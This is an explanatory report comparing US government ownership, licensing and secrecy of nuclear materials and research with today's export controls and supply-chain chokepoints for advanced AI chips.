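# Government control of advanced chip supply and secrecy of related research

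## What do governments control, and by what means?

A dual-use technology has both civilian and military (or otherwise dangerous) uses. Enriched uranium can fuel a power station or a bomb, and a cipher can protect bank transfers or military orders. States that want the civilian benefits of such a technology without giving a rival the military ones have three main instruments. They can own the key inputs, require a licence from anyone who makes, buys, sells or uses them, or keep the research secret. The United States used all three on nuclear energy after 1945, and tried licensing and secrecy on cryptography. Since October 2022 it has placed broad export restrictions on advanced AI chips, the processors that companies use to train and run large AI models.

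Chips in general are dual-use, but *How Domestic Institutions Shape the Global Tech War*, by Bradford, Li and Waxman, points out that civilian products now need more advanced chips than weapons do. The latest iPhone might contain three-nanometre chips, while the newest US stealth fighter still uses ninety-nanometre chips from about twenty years ago. (The nanometre figure is a trade label for a manufacturing generation; smaller means newer.) AI is closing that gap. The paper cites a forecast in a National Academies study that the US military will increasingly need the most advanced AI processors, and press reports that China has used advanced US chip technology in work on hypersonic missiles, cryptography and surveillance.

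Most power reactors burn uranium that is far less enriched than bomb material, so an inspector with the right instrument can tell the two apart. Ch hardware can't be separated into civilian and military types in this way, because the same processor can train a chatbot and run a missile simulation. US rules therefore sort chips largely by computing power. They use total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak operations per second, in trillions, times the bit length of the operation. A chip that performs 1,000 trillion eight-bit operations a second has a TPP of 8,000. If it handles four-bit numbers twice as fast, as is usual, its TPP is still 8,000, so the choice of number format makes little difference.

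### From design to data centre

An AI chip starts as a design, stored as a set of computer files. Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD in the United States and Huawei in China account for the large majority of the world's AI computing capacity, according to estimates in *AI Chip Sales*, a database from the research group Epoch AI. Nvidia sells to almost everyone, while Google designs chips mostly for its own use, with Broadcom's help.

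To make a chip from its design, a factory needs lithography machines, which use lasers and mirrors to print the circuit pattern on a thin disc of silicon called a wafer. The Dutch company ASML builds the most advanced ones and is the only commercial supplier of the extreme-ultraviolet type, which prints the finest patterns. Bradford and colleagues note that ASML assembles its machines from subsystems made in California and Connecticut. These American parts give the US government a legal means of controlling a Dutch product.

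Fabrication comes next, in plants known as fabs. The Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes chips that other firms have designed, and how dominant it looks depends on what one counts. TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) gives TSMC 72.5% of the contract chipmaking market in the second quarter of 2026, far ahead of Samsung at 5.9% and China's SMIC at 5.4%. That count includes plain chips for televisions and power supplies. IDC (2026), which also counts companies that manufacture their own designs, expects a TSMC share of 44% for the year. For control of AI the relevant slice is the most advanced chips, and there CNAS's *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026) puts TSMC at roughly 90%. (CNAS, the Center for a New American Security, is a Washington think tank that takes no institutional positions on policy; the paper's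 three authors argue for restricting chip sales to China.)

The 90% figure comes from a 2024 press article and may now be a little high. TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) records that Intel and Samsung brought two-nanometre chips to market in the first quarter of 2026, before TSMC. But those chips were processors for laptops and phones, and Nvidia, AMD and other AI chip designers still rely on TSMC.

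The processor also needs memory beside it that can supply data fast enough. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) does this by stacking several memory dies (a die is one chip cut from a wafer). Three firms make practically all of it. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) gives SK Hynix 50%, Samsung 33% and Micron 18% for the second quarter of 2026 (the total exceeds 100% because of rounding). A year earlier SK Hynix had 64% and Samsung 15%, so the ranking can change quickly, even though the three firms have stayed the same. The Chinese company CXMT is absent from the HBM ranking, but it makes DRAM, the ordinary working memory on which HBM is based. It held 9% of the DRAM market in the third quarter, according to The Korea Times' *Samsung retains top spots in global DRAM market in Q3* (2026).

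Packaging joins the processor dies and the memory stacks on one base. TSMC also dominates this step, and nearly every major AI chip goes through its CoWoS process. IDC reports a CoWoS capacity target of 125,000 wafers a month. A shortage of packaging capacity held back the whole industry in 2023. The shortage has eased since, but CNAS reports that limited CoWoS supply led analysts to cut their forecast of Google's 2026 output from four million chips to three million.

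Server makers such as Foxconn, Dell and Supermicro then mount the finished chips on boards with conventional processors, ordinary memory and networking chips. More firms compete at this stage than at any earlier one. The chain narrows again at the data centre because few companies can afford to fill one. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, though its data do not capture every owner. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* attributes about a quarter of all the computing power sold since 2022 to Google alone, and around three quarters of that runs on Google's own chips. The other four companies depend mainly on Nvidia's.

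A country cut off from chip supply cannot replace it quickly, because a fab takes two to four years to build and sometimes longer. No government has all of the supply chain's chokepoints on its own soil. The leading designers are American, the lithography is Dutch, the fabrication and packaging are mostly Taiwanese, and two of the three HBM makers are South Korean. The United States can command some of these firms directly, but for the rest it needs either the cooperation of allies or rules that apply to American parts and software abroad.

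### Ownership, licensing and secrecy

A government can control a material or product by owning it, so that anyone else who uses it does so on the government's terms. The clearest case is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made the US government the owner of the country's fissionable material. Chips have no equivalent so far. The US government took a stake of about 10% in Intel in 2025, but owning shares in a chipmaker does not give it title to any processors.

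Licensing leaves property in private hands but requires permission for particular acts, such as selling it abroad or operating it. This is cheaper than government ownership and leaves the market running, but it has two gaps. First, an act that the rule does not list needs no permission. A rule about shipping chips, for example, does not by itself cover remote access, which is using a chip's computing power over a network without possessing the chip. Second, the licensing office depends heavily on what applicants tell it. The US rule that allows sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China, for instance, requires exporters to certify that the shipments take no capacity away from American buyers. A CNAS paper questions how any company could credibly certify this, since all AI chips draw on the same pool of wafers, memory and packaging.

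The state keeps information secret by forbidding people who know it from passing it on, or by limiting who may learn it.

Some tools do not fit these categories. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require private companies to supply goods for national defence. This falls somewhere between ownership and licensing, because the government directs the companies without owning them. In *AI Policy Levers*, Fischer, Leung and colleagues (2021) ranked ten tools by how likely the US government was to use them on AI for national security. Export controls came third, after research funding and limits on foreign investment. Secrecy orders on patents came sixth, the Defense Production Act eighth, and automatic secrecy, as applied to nuclear information, last. The high ranking of export controls fits later events, since the chip rules arrived the following year. The secrecy tools ranked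 low because Fischer and colleagues judged that the government was unlikely to use them unless security fears rose sharply, so their ranking is weaker evidence of what it would do in a crisis.

### Counting things, recalling information

Chips are physical objects, so governments can count and confiscate them. A government that knows how many chips the fabs have shipped can subtract the number it can find to work out how many are missing. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) base a treaty proposal on this in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt the development of AI that far exceeds human ability. They think verification is practical because AI chips are expensive and specialised, and frontier work takes thousands of them. Their draft would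 forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, about $500,000 worth at 2025 prices, outside monitored facilities.

The plan for research relies on legal prohibitions, backed by interviews and whistleblowers, because ideas cannot be audited the way a stock of chips can. Someone who passes on a method still has it, copies are easy to make, and a court order to delete a file does not erase anyone's memory of its contents. Once a paper is public, every reader is a potential source. Controls on information therefore have to work before release, which pushes governments towards prior restraint, a legal ban on speech or publication before it happens. A single failure can also undo years of success, whereas a state that loses track of a hundred chips still controls the rest.

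Advanced chips are hard to count. Epoch AI estimates sales using only company statements, analyst estimates and press reports, and the uncertainty range for most of its estimates spans a factor of about two. It converts every model into H100-equivalents (a Google TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million). A government that could demand shipping records would count more accurately, but it would still have to find the chips after delivery, and exported chips do not currently report their location.

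Information is often less useful than it looks. A published account of how extreme-ultraviolet lithography works does not let a reader build a laser with 450,000 parts. Much of what ASML and TSMC know lies in how their engineers and suppliers work, so a leaked document would contain only part of it. There is probably more for secrecy to protect in such crafts than in a short algorithm, which competent programmers can use the day they read it.

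Better research methods can partly replace chips. ChatGPT reportedly needed 10,000 of the most advanced chips available for its training. The Chinese company DeepSeek later claimed comparable results with about 2,000 less powerful ones, as Bradford and colleagues recount. The claim is DeepSeek's own, and one training run is a poor guide to everything a company spends on research. But if better methods keep lowering the number of chips needed for a given result, controls on chips alone will become less effective. Scher and colleagues accept this, so their treaty restricts research as well as hardware.

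### The legal vocabulary

*Classification* is a government decision to keep information secret. An authorized official marks a document Confidential, Secret or Top Secret, and a reader then needs both a clearance at that level and a reason to know the contents. In the United States, ordinary classification covers only information that the government owns, produces or controls, so it normally does not apply to what a company or university team discovers with its own money.

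Two US laws give the government more control over private work. Under the Atomic Energy Act, *Restricted Data* covers information on nuclear weapons, on the production of special nuclear material (plutonium and enriched uranium) and on the use of that material for energy. Such information is *born secret*, meaning that it is legally secret from the moment anyone conceives it, without an official decision. The narrower Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the patent office issue a *secrecy order*, which forbids an inventor to disclose the content of a patent application. In 2021, Fischer and colleagues thought the government might already have issued a few such orders on AI inventions, but they expected the orders to have little effect because the law does not apply to inventors who never seek a patent, and AI researchers tend to post their results online immediately.

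An *export licence* is government permission to send a controlled item, software or technical knowledge abroad. Most goods don't need one. In the United States, the *Bureau of Industry and Security* (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, handles licences for dual-use goods. An exporter tells BIS what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what it will be used for. BIS consults other departments, including Defense, State and Energy, and can approve the export, refuse it or attach conditions.

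US export licensing covers information as well as goods, even when the information is shared inside the United States. If a chip company in California shows controlled manufacturing instructions to an engineer who is a foreign national without permanent residence, US rules treat this as an export to the engineer's home country, called a *deemed export*, and the company may need a licence first. The main limit on controlling information this way is the *fundamental research exclusion*, which generally exempts research intended for open publication from export controls.

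The table gives one nuclear and one chip example for each instrument. The chip example for secrecy is a power the government holds but may not have used on an AI chip.

| Instrument | Acts on | Nuclear example | Chip example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | An object | Fissionable material under the 1946 Act | US government's stake in Intel |
| Licensing | A transaction | Licence to hold enriched uranium | BIS licence to ship AI chips to China |
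| Secrecy | Information | Restricted Data on bomb design | Secrecy order on a chip patent application |

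## Why did the US government own all fissile material, and why did it stop?

President Truman signed the first US law on atomic energy, the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, on 1 August 1946. By then the government already owned nearly everything the law would cover. The army's Manhattan Project had built the plants that made the wartime bombs, and there was no private nuclear industry to buy out. Nobody knew what such an industry might be worth. Congress conceded in the Act that nobody could yet determine how civilian atomic energy would affect society, and it expected to revise the law from time to time.

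Fissile material is hard to obtain. Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope (variant of the element) that readily sustains a chain reaction. A bomb-maker must either enrich uranium (raise its share of uranium-235) or run uranium through a reactor, which turns some of it into plutonium. Both methods require large industrial plants. The 1946 Act called the products "fissionable material", and later US law calls them "special nuclear material".

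Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld's *Atomic Energy Acts* attributes the law to US officials' wish to keep a monopoly on nuclear weapons and to fears in Congress that someone might divert material from government plants. Licensing could also have dealt with diversion, but ownership gave the government a simpler position because private users would only be borrowing the fissionable material. If a user broke the safety rules or used the material for a purpose not stated in his application, the government could recall it as its own property.

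### What the 1946 Act put in public hands

The Act made the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), a new civilian agency run by five presidential appointees, the owner of all fissionable material "now or hereafter produced". A laboratory that lawfully made a little in private research received compensation and might be allowed to keep it on the premises, but could not own it. Nobody could possess or transfer the material without the AEC's permission, and private import and export were illegal altogether. The AEC could distribute material for research, medical treatment or licensed uses, with or without charge, as long as no applicant received enough to build a bomb.

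The AEC also owned every plant capable of producing fissionable material, except for research equipment too small to make enough for a bomb within a reasonable time. Companies needed a licence to manufacture these plants or parts designed specially for them, unless they did so for research.

As a side effect, this prevented companies from owning nuclear power reactors, even if they had no interest in plutonium. A uranium-fuelled reactor makes plutonium as it runs, and Congress had barred the AEC from licensing private activities that produced fissionable material as a by-product. The AEC could sell utilities any usable energy from its own production plants. Before it licensed any other industrial use, it had to report on the social, economic and international effects, and then wait until Congress had been in session for ninety days.

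The government regulated ore less strictly than fissile material. A prospector could own a uranium mine, and the AEC could not demand reports on ore still in the ground. Once it was mined, every transfer or export needed a licence, apart from quantities too small to matter. The AEC could guarantee prices to encourage mining, and could requisition ore, or land containing it, if it paid compensation. Private miners thus took the risks of exploration but had only one large customer, because nobody else could lawfully turn their uranium into anything explosive.

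Congress abolished patents on inventions useful solely for producing fissionable material or for atomic weapons. It revoked existing ones and compensated their owners. Inventors could still patent inventions that also had other uses, but they could not enforce those patents against weapons work, the production of fissionable material or nuclear research. Anyone who made an invention useful for bombs or bomb material had to report it to the AEC within sixty days or file a patent application. The AEC also had to declare some civilian patents "affected with the public interest". It and its licensees could then use the invention for a reasonable royalty, and no court could stop them. A company that spent heavily on reactor design might have to share the result with competitors.

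Anyone who deliberately broke the rules on plants or material faced up to five years in prison. If they meant to injure the United States, they could be sentenced to death, but only if a jury recommended it. The Act also made the related knowledge secret, under the label "Restricted Data".

### Government plants, private operators

The AEC took over the wartime plants on 1 January 1947. It kept the army's practice of hiring corporations to operate plants and laboratories, which the government had previously done only in national emergencies (Buck 1983, *A History of the Atomic Energy Commission*). The 1946 Act required operators to produce fissionable material in plants the AEC owned, get permission before subcontracting, submit reports, admit inspectors frequently and follow the AEC's security rules. It also required the president to decide at least once a year how much material the plants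 should make, and the Federal Bureau of Investigation to investigate every employee who would see secret data.

The system could grow quickly. After the Korean War began in 1950, the AEC spent three billion dollars in three years on new plants, including uranium enrichment works in Kentucky and Ohio and five reactors in South Carolina for making plutonium and tritium, a form of hydrogen used in thermonuclear bombs. A private company probably would not have built these at its own risk for a single customer. Buck notes that military programmes took most of the AEC's budget for two decades. So in its early years, government ownership was mainly a way of running an arms programme, and there was little civilian business for it to hold back.

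### Buying uranium to keep it from rivals

US law did not apply to ore in other countries, so the government bought it. The richest ore came from the Shinkolobwe mine in the Belgian Congo. A wartime contract, described in U.S. Department of Energy records, gave the United States first claim on the uranium in similar ore mined before 27 May 1943 and still stored there. The seller also valued the radium in the ore highly, so the US government had to recover 98% of the radium from the richest grade and pay $12 for every milligram below that amount.

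In 1944 the United States and Britain set up the Combined Development Trust to buy rights to uranium and thorium, a metal that reactors can also turn into bomb material. The Nuclear Museum describes this as part of an effort by General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, to keep ore from the Soviet Union and other countries. The U.S. Department of State's *The Belgian Minister for Foreign Affairs* records the main deal, an agreement to deliver Congolese ore containing about 3.44 million pounds (1,560 tonnes) of uranium oxide. Belgium granted exclusive rights to the Shinkolobwe mine's output in 1945, and Brazil and the Netherlands agreed to keep their supplies out of Soviet hands. According to an archive description at History Commons, all the available ore went to the United States during the war, and Britain negotiated a share afterwards.

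The policy looked successful in December 1945, when Groves (1945), writing as chairman of the Trust, reported that its member countries controlled 97% of uranium output from the countries then producing it. That figure left out deposits that nobody was yet mining. Groves also mentioned large bodies of poorer ore in Sweden and in South Africa, which was part of the British Empire. Meanwhile, the Soviet Union was mining uranium in East Germany and Czechoslovakia as well as at home.

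The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949. *How a rich uranium mine thrust the Congo into the centre of the Cold War*, a book extract published in The Conversation, describes the shock in Washington and London, where neither government had known that the Soviet programme was so far along. The ore purchases may have delayed the Soviet Union somewhat, since poor ore takes more labour to process. But uranium is common at low concentrations, and a state that wants a bomb badly enough will pay far more for ore than a power company would.

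### The plan for an international owner

While Congress debated the 1946 Act, the State Department worked on a plan to give similar powers to an international body. A committee under Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, asked five consultants for proposals. Their chairman was David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government-owned power producer. Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) delivered *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* in March after about seven weeks' work.

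The Acheson-Lilienthal Report argued that the United States could not rely on secrecy. Competent scientists everywhere knew the basic physics, and building a bomb took much the same industry that countries wanted for their prosperity. A treaty that simply banned bombs would have left each government running its own mines and plants while foreign inspectors looked for cheating. Acheson's committee wrote in its covering letter that an agency with "merely police-like powers" offered little hope of security.

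The consultants therefore proposed an Atomic Development Authority. Their text, the U.S. Department of State's *Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, required this body to own or lease every useful deposit of uranium and thorium in the world, build and run the production plants, and carry out all research on nuclear explosives. The authority could license governments to do other research and to run power reactors of types judged safe. Ownership was meant to make inspection easier. If no country may lawfully mine uranium, an inspector who finds a national mine has found a violation and need not work out what the mine is for.

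One idea for enlarging the licensed part was denaturing, or mixing fissile material with something that makes it harder to use in a bomb. A comment on the Acheson-Lilienthal report warned that denaturing alone could not make the system safe.

The United States would give up its position in stages, starting with raw materials, then industrial plants and finally explosives. Acheson's committee estimated that the first release of information, which the negotiations themselves required, might save as much as a year for a country with the industry, scientists and ore to build a bomb in five years. The plan set no date for the United States to stop making bombs, which was presumably the date the Soviet Union cared about most.

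Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Truman had chosen as US delegate, presented an altered version to the United Nations in June 1946. *Liminal 1946* (Wellerstein 2013) describes the changes. Baruch wanted governments to agree in advance how to deal with violations, and he wanted to prevent permanent members of the Security Council from vetoing enforcement. The United States would keep its small stockpile until the Soviet Union had shown that it was not building a bomb. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, responded with a plan that also banned atomic weapons, but under which the United States would disarm at once and each state would then police itself. In July the US military tested two bombs at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. By September Baruch was telling Truman that he saw no prospect of agreement.

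Historians disagree about how much of this was Baruch's fault. Oppenheimer thought the changes had caused the plan to fail, while Wellerstein finds several of them astute because later arms control treaties faced the same questions about violations and inspection. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews work that draws lessons from the episode. Boudreaux and colleagues, for example, think the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it saw it as an attempt to lock in American dominance. Zaidi and Dafoe put more weight on Cold War tension, concern for sovereignty, excessive secrecy and US domestic politics.

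The gentler original plan would probably have failed too, because it required a foreign body to run mines and plants on Soviet soil when Stalin was secretly building a bomb and would not even admit inspectors. Its technical premise held up better. The UN's *First Report of the Atomic Energy Commission to the Security Council* (December 1946) accepted that uranium and thorium were the only known raw materials for nuclear fuel, so an owner of both would have controlled the whole field.

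Congress had allowed for an international owner in the 1946 Act. Any provision of the Act that conflicted with a later international agreement would lapse. Countries reached no such agreement, and the AEC kept ownership of the fissile material.

### Private reactors, then private fuel

By 1954 the case for the US government's monopoly had weakened. The Soviet Union had the bomb and had tested a thermonuclear device in August 1953, and the United States had enough uranium for its own military needs. The encyclopedia entry *Atomic Energy Act 68 Stat 919 (1954)* reports complaints that the existing law left too little room for private business, put too much weight on military work, and kept so much secret that the country could not share technical information abroad. Republicans on the joint congressional committee for atomic energy had been drafting amendments since 1950. Many Democrats still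 thought that only the government should run nuclear power stations, but President Eisenhower wanted both a private nuclear industry and cooperation with friendly countries.

The *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* let companies own reactors but not the fuel. Companies needed one licence to build a reactor and another to operate it. The Act also gave them more generous patent rights and better access to technical data. The government kept title to the fuel because Congress still found government ownership essential to national defence, according to CustomsMobile, which publishes an annotated version of the code. Under each reactor licence, the government also owned any special nuclear material the reactor produced, including plutonium that a utility made while generating electricity.

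Companies built reactors on these terms, using leased fuel. Buck counts nine independent or cooperative industry projects by the end of 1957, which together could have supplied almost 800,000 kilowatts by the mid-1960s, less than one large modern reactor produces. Much of this early work needed public money or help, and it faced real technical problems. In December 1963 the Jersey Central Power and Light Company ordered a reactor for Oyster Creek in New Jersey. Buck describes it as the first that an American utility had chosen on cost alone, without government assistance.

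A few months later, the government gave up its title. The U.S. Congress (1964) repealed the ownership section and ended any government claim to material that rested on that section alone. President Johnson (1964), in *Remarks Upon Signing Bill Permitting Private Ownership of Nuclear Materials*, called compulsory government ownership "no longer appropriate for our growing civilian industry". He had already ordered a 25% cut in the production of enriched uranium, so the government was not short of it.

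The 1964 law first allowed private ownership of reactor fuel and then required it. After 1970 the AEC could supply fuel to power companies only by selling it, and existing leases had to end by 30 June 1973. To soften the change, the AEC promised to buy plutonium from certain licensed reactors at guaranteed prices until the end of 1970. From 1969 it also offered to enrich customers' uranium. Because the AEC owned the enrichment plants, a utility could own its fuel and still depend on the government for the hardest step in making it.

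Congress allowed private ownership but kept much of the government's control. Nobody could own, possess, transfer, import or export special nuclear material without a licence, and the AEC had to refuse one if it found that granting it would harm national defence or pose an unreasonable risk to public health and safety. The AEC could still requisition the material, but now had to pay for it.

### Counting kilograms

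Title says who may sell a kilogram of plutonium, but a government worried about bombs mainly needs to know where the kilogram is. That is the purpose of nuclear material accounting. A plant operator records what comes in and goes out, and at intervals stops to measure what is there. The calculation works like a shop's stocktaking:

*material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock*

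A plant that starts with 100 kilograms of fissile material, receives 40 and ships 50 should have 90 left. If a measurement shows 88, two kilograms are unaccounted for. They may be stuck in the pipework, an instrument may have been inaccurate, or someone may have stolen them. Inspectors compare the operator's books with their own measurements, and put seals and cameras on stored material so they don't have to reweigh everything at each visit.

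The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which opened in Vienna in 1957, checks civilian material in this way in most of the world. It compares any loss with a *significant quantity*, roughly the amount that might be enough to make a bomb.

| Material | Significant quantity |
|---|---|
| Plutonium | 8 kg |
| Uranium enriched to 20% or more | 25 kg of uranium-235 |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20% | 75 kg of uranium-235 |

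Eight kilograms of plutonium metal would take up little more space than a soft-drink can. Ordinary reactor fuel is much bulkier. At 4% enrichment, it takes nearly two tonnes of uranium to hold 75 kilograms of uranium-235. The thresholds allow for losses in manufacture, so a bomb can contain less. Wellerstein notes that the US government has disclosed that the Nagasaki bomb contained about six kilograms of plutonium.

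Accounting works best for countable items such as sealed fuel rods. It works less well in a plant that dissolves used fuel to extract plutonium. If such a plant handles 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1%, the uncertainty is 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. Cameras and frequent inspections reduce the danger, but no one can confirm from the accounts alone that nothing is missing. Government ownership would not solve this, because a publicly owned plant has the same pipes and instruments.

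### What ownership depended on, and what it cost

The monopoly was fairly easy to run because the government had held it from the start. Congress had very few private holders to compensate in 1946, whereas a government that wanted to own today's AI chips would face a large industry that already owns them. Only a few enormous plants could produce the material, and the government had paid for them. The government was also by far the biggest user, so it rarely had to decide between competing private claims. Contractors supplied the engineering skill that a new agency lacked.

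The ban on private power reactors from 1946 to 1954 probably harmed civilian industry more than government ownership of the fuel did. Under the ban, a company could take part in nuclear power only as a contractor or adviser, with weak patent rights and little access to technical data. Leasing was less of a burden, and it may have helped early projects, since utilities did not have to pay for their whole fuel stock upfront. But it left every reactor owner dependent on one supplier, the AEC, which was also the regulator and the country's main promoter of nuclear power. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld describe complaints in the 1970s about this conflict of interest. In 1974 Congress split the AEC and gave regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

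It is uncertain how many reactors the monopoly prevented. Some of the delay would have happened anyway, because nuclear power was not competitive with coal or oil during the years of the ban. The industry grew very fast after 1964. In 1962 the AEC had expected 40,000 megawatts of nuclear capacity by 1980, but by the end of 1974 American utilities had 232,000 megawatts running, under construction or on order. Private ownership of fuel does not explain all of this growth, since Oyster Creek came before the law and utilities could keep leasing fuel until the middle of 1973.

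## How did nuclear research become secret by law, and did secrecy work?

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the government control over nuclear information as well as uranium, and the controls on information have outlasted government ownership of reactor fuel. Physicists had begun keeping nuclear research secret in 1939, when no law required it.

In December 1938 the German chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann split uranium with neutrons. If each split (or fission) released enough new neutrons, those could split more atoms, and the resulting chain reaction might drive a power station or a bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, had been thinking about chain reactions since 1933. He had patented his early ideas and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. When he heard about fission in January 1939, he wanted physicists in the democracies to stop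 publishing on it.

### Szilard's campaign

Weart uses letters and interviews in *Scientists with a secret* to reconstruct Szilard's attempt to keep fission research secret. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, responded to the idea with "Nuts!" because he doubted that fission would release enough neutrons for a chain reaction. In February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris, whose group was working on the same question, and said he would cable if the Americans agreed on a plan. When no cable came for weeks, the French assumed Szilard had dropped the idea and published their finding that fission releases neutrons.

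By then Fermi and Szilard had found the same thing. Fermi thought publication was basic to scientific morality, but he went along with the majority and asked the *Physical Review* to hold the Columbia papers. With those papers on hold, Szilard's friends cabled Paris on 31 March to propose that physicists send papers to journals as usual, to establish who had been first, and that the journals delay printing them. Manuscripts would circulate privately among laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark. Two prominent British physicists promised support, a group in Washington agreed to withhold future papers, and Niels Bohr agreed to the plan despite his doubts.

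Joliot refused because he disliked secrecy on principle and thought a bomb was many years away, if it was possible at all. His group also needed credit for its discoveries to raise money for work on nuclear power, and a news report had just wrongly described the French result as confirmation of an American one. He and his colleagues doubted that everyone would honour a pact that, as far as they knew, only two refugees were promoting. They also expected private copies to reach Germany anyway.

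On 22 April 1939, *Nature* published the French estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). The estimate convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. Scientists in Britain and Germany wrote to their governments, and both countries began official research.

The scheme needed almost every laboratory to take part, because any that kept publishing would take the credit from those that stopped. Szilard saw this problem and later suggested extra pay for young physicists who gave up publications. The US government's new Uranium Committee showed no interest in controls. At its meeting in April 1940, an admiral attending as an observer suggested that the scientists censor themselves.

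American physicists began withholding papers on fission in June 1940, as German troops overran France. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, asked journal editors to send such papers to his committee before publication. The committee, which had no legal powers, released harmless papers and circulated sensitive ones to a few researchers, promising to publish them later under their original dates. That same month, the *Physical Review* printed a letter from Berkeley on the making of neptunium, the first step towards plutonium. British scientists protested, and the lapse helped to settle the argument over secrecy. Szilard had just persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to withhold a paper in which he predicted that reactors could make a new fissionable element, later named plutonium. Turner had not realised that he was describing the easiest route to a bomb.

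The lack of published research revealed the secrecy. Quist's *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* reports that a Soviet physicist noticed how few American articles on the atomic nucleus appeared in 1940 and 1941, and concluded that the United States had made the subject secret.

### The graphite measurement

The most famous withheld result was a measurement of how readily carbon absorbs neutrons. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. The two main candidates were graphite, a form of carbon, and heavy water, which contains a rare, heavier form of hydrogen. Industry already made graphite by the ton, but heavy water was very scarce. In spring 1940 Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbed few enough neutrons for graphite to work. Szilard asked Fermi to keep the figure secret, and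 Fermi lost his temper. George Pegram, the senior physicist who oversaw the Columbia group, eventually asked him to agree.

In January 1941 Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen in Heidelberg measured German graphite and concluded that carbon absorbed too many neutrons. The German project then relied on heavy water and never had enough of it. Weart thinks publishing the American figure for carbon's absorption might conceivably have changed the course of the war, and Quist also thinks it might have changed the direction of the German project.

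Park, Herzele and Koeth dispute this in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (2024). They reanalyzed the wartime measurements using a modern computer simulation. The figures below are for pure carbon and measure, in millibarns, how likely a nucleus is to absorb a passing neutron.

| Source of figure | Absorption by carbon |
|---|---|
| Heisenberg's prediction, 1939 | 3.0 |
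| Anderson and Fermi, 1940 (withheld) | 3.0 |
| Bothe and Jensen, 1941 | 7.5 ± 1 |
| US repeat measurement, 1942 | 4.9 |
| Modern simulation | 3.15 |

A German colleague had calculated that a graphite reactor could work only if the figure was below 7.8, so Bothe's result left almost no margin. His graphite contained about seven parts per million of boron, which absorbs neutrons very strongly. He had tried to allow for impurities by burning a sample and measuring the ash, but much of the boron escapes during burning. Fermi's team had encountered the same puzzle two weeks before Bothe did. Both sides also used a value about a fifth too low for how often carbon scatters neutrons. Park and colleagues think Fermi's nearly correct result of 1940 was luck.

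Wilhelm Hanle at Göttingen found the boron within months. The German army knew about the impurity when it reviewed the project in February 1942, but it rejected graphite because it thought purer carbon was practically impossible to make. Graphite comes from coke, and the German steel industry was severely short of coke. Ordinary American graphite was purer than the German kind, but it left so little margin that Szilard and Fermi seriously considered other moderators, until physicists found an unusually pure petroleum coke from Pennsylvania in the winter of 1941–42. They then had manufacturers run the furnaces hotter, and the work received the highest priority in the US war economy.

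This greatly weakens the older story. Heisenberg had already predicted the figure that Pegram suppressed, so publication would have supported his prediction and pointed to the impurities that Hanle later found. But it would not have supplied the coke, because Germany's imports of American petroleum coke had ended in January 1940, before Fermi made his measurement. After the war Heisenberg blamed Bothe's error, but doing so also took the blame off himself. Withholding the paper may have caused Germany some months of confusion. German secrecy may have prolonged it, since the army distributed reports only to those it thought needed them, and Bothe apparently never learned of Hanle's result directly.

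Hatz reports that another researcher, Katja Grace, similarly finds that Szilard's efforts had limited or ambiguous success, though they probably helped later censorship develop.

### Compartments and the Smyth Report

The US government began organising secrecy in the summer of 1940 through the National Defense Research Committee, a body of civilian scientists who advised the armed forces. The committee adopted compartmentalisation, under which each person learns only what his task requires. Quist traces this rule to the scientific administrators, who wanted to convince officers that academics could keep secrets, though scientists later blamed the army for it. General Groves then enforced compartmentalisation strictly throughout the Manhattan Project. His staff split up blueprints and spread orders for raw materials among suppliers so that no outsider could guess what the parts were for.

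Secrecy hid the bomb project from the American public and most of the government until Hiroshima, but it also slowed the work. Szilard told the Senate in December 1945 that compartmentalisation had stopped American scientists from realising in 1940 that they could produce enough uranium-235 for a bomb. British scientists, who could talk to each other, worked it out and informed Washington in mid-1941. Szilard claimed that without this delay the United States would probably have had bombs before the invasion of Europe. Nobody can test that claim, and Szilard had quarrelled with the army for years, but Quist agrees that secretive officials probably delayed the American effort significantly. One of them failed to pass on an early draft of the British findings.

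A second case is easier to check. The navy had a pilot plant for enriching uranium by thermal diffusion, which separates isotopes with heat. Groves knew of it by December 1942, but the Manhattan Project did not adopt the method until 1944. By Szilard's account, Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, heard about the navy's work only because at least two scientists broke the secrecy rules.

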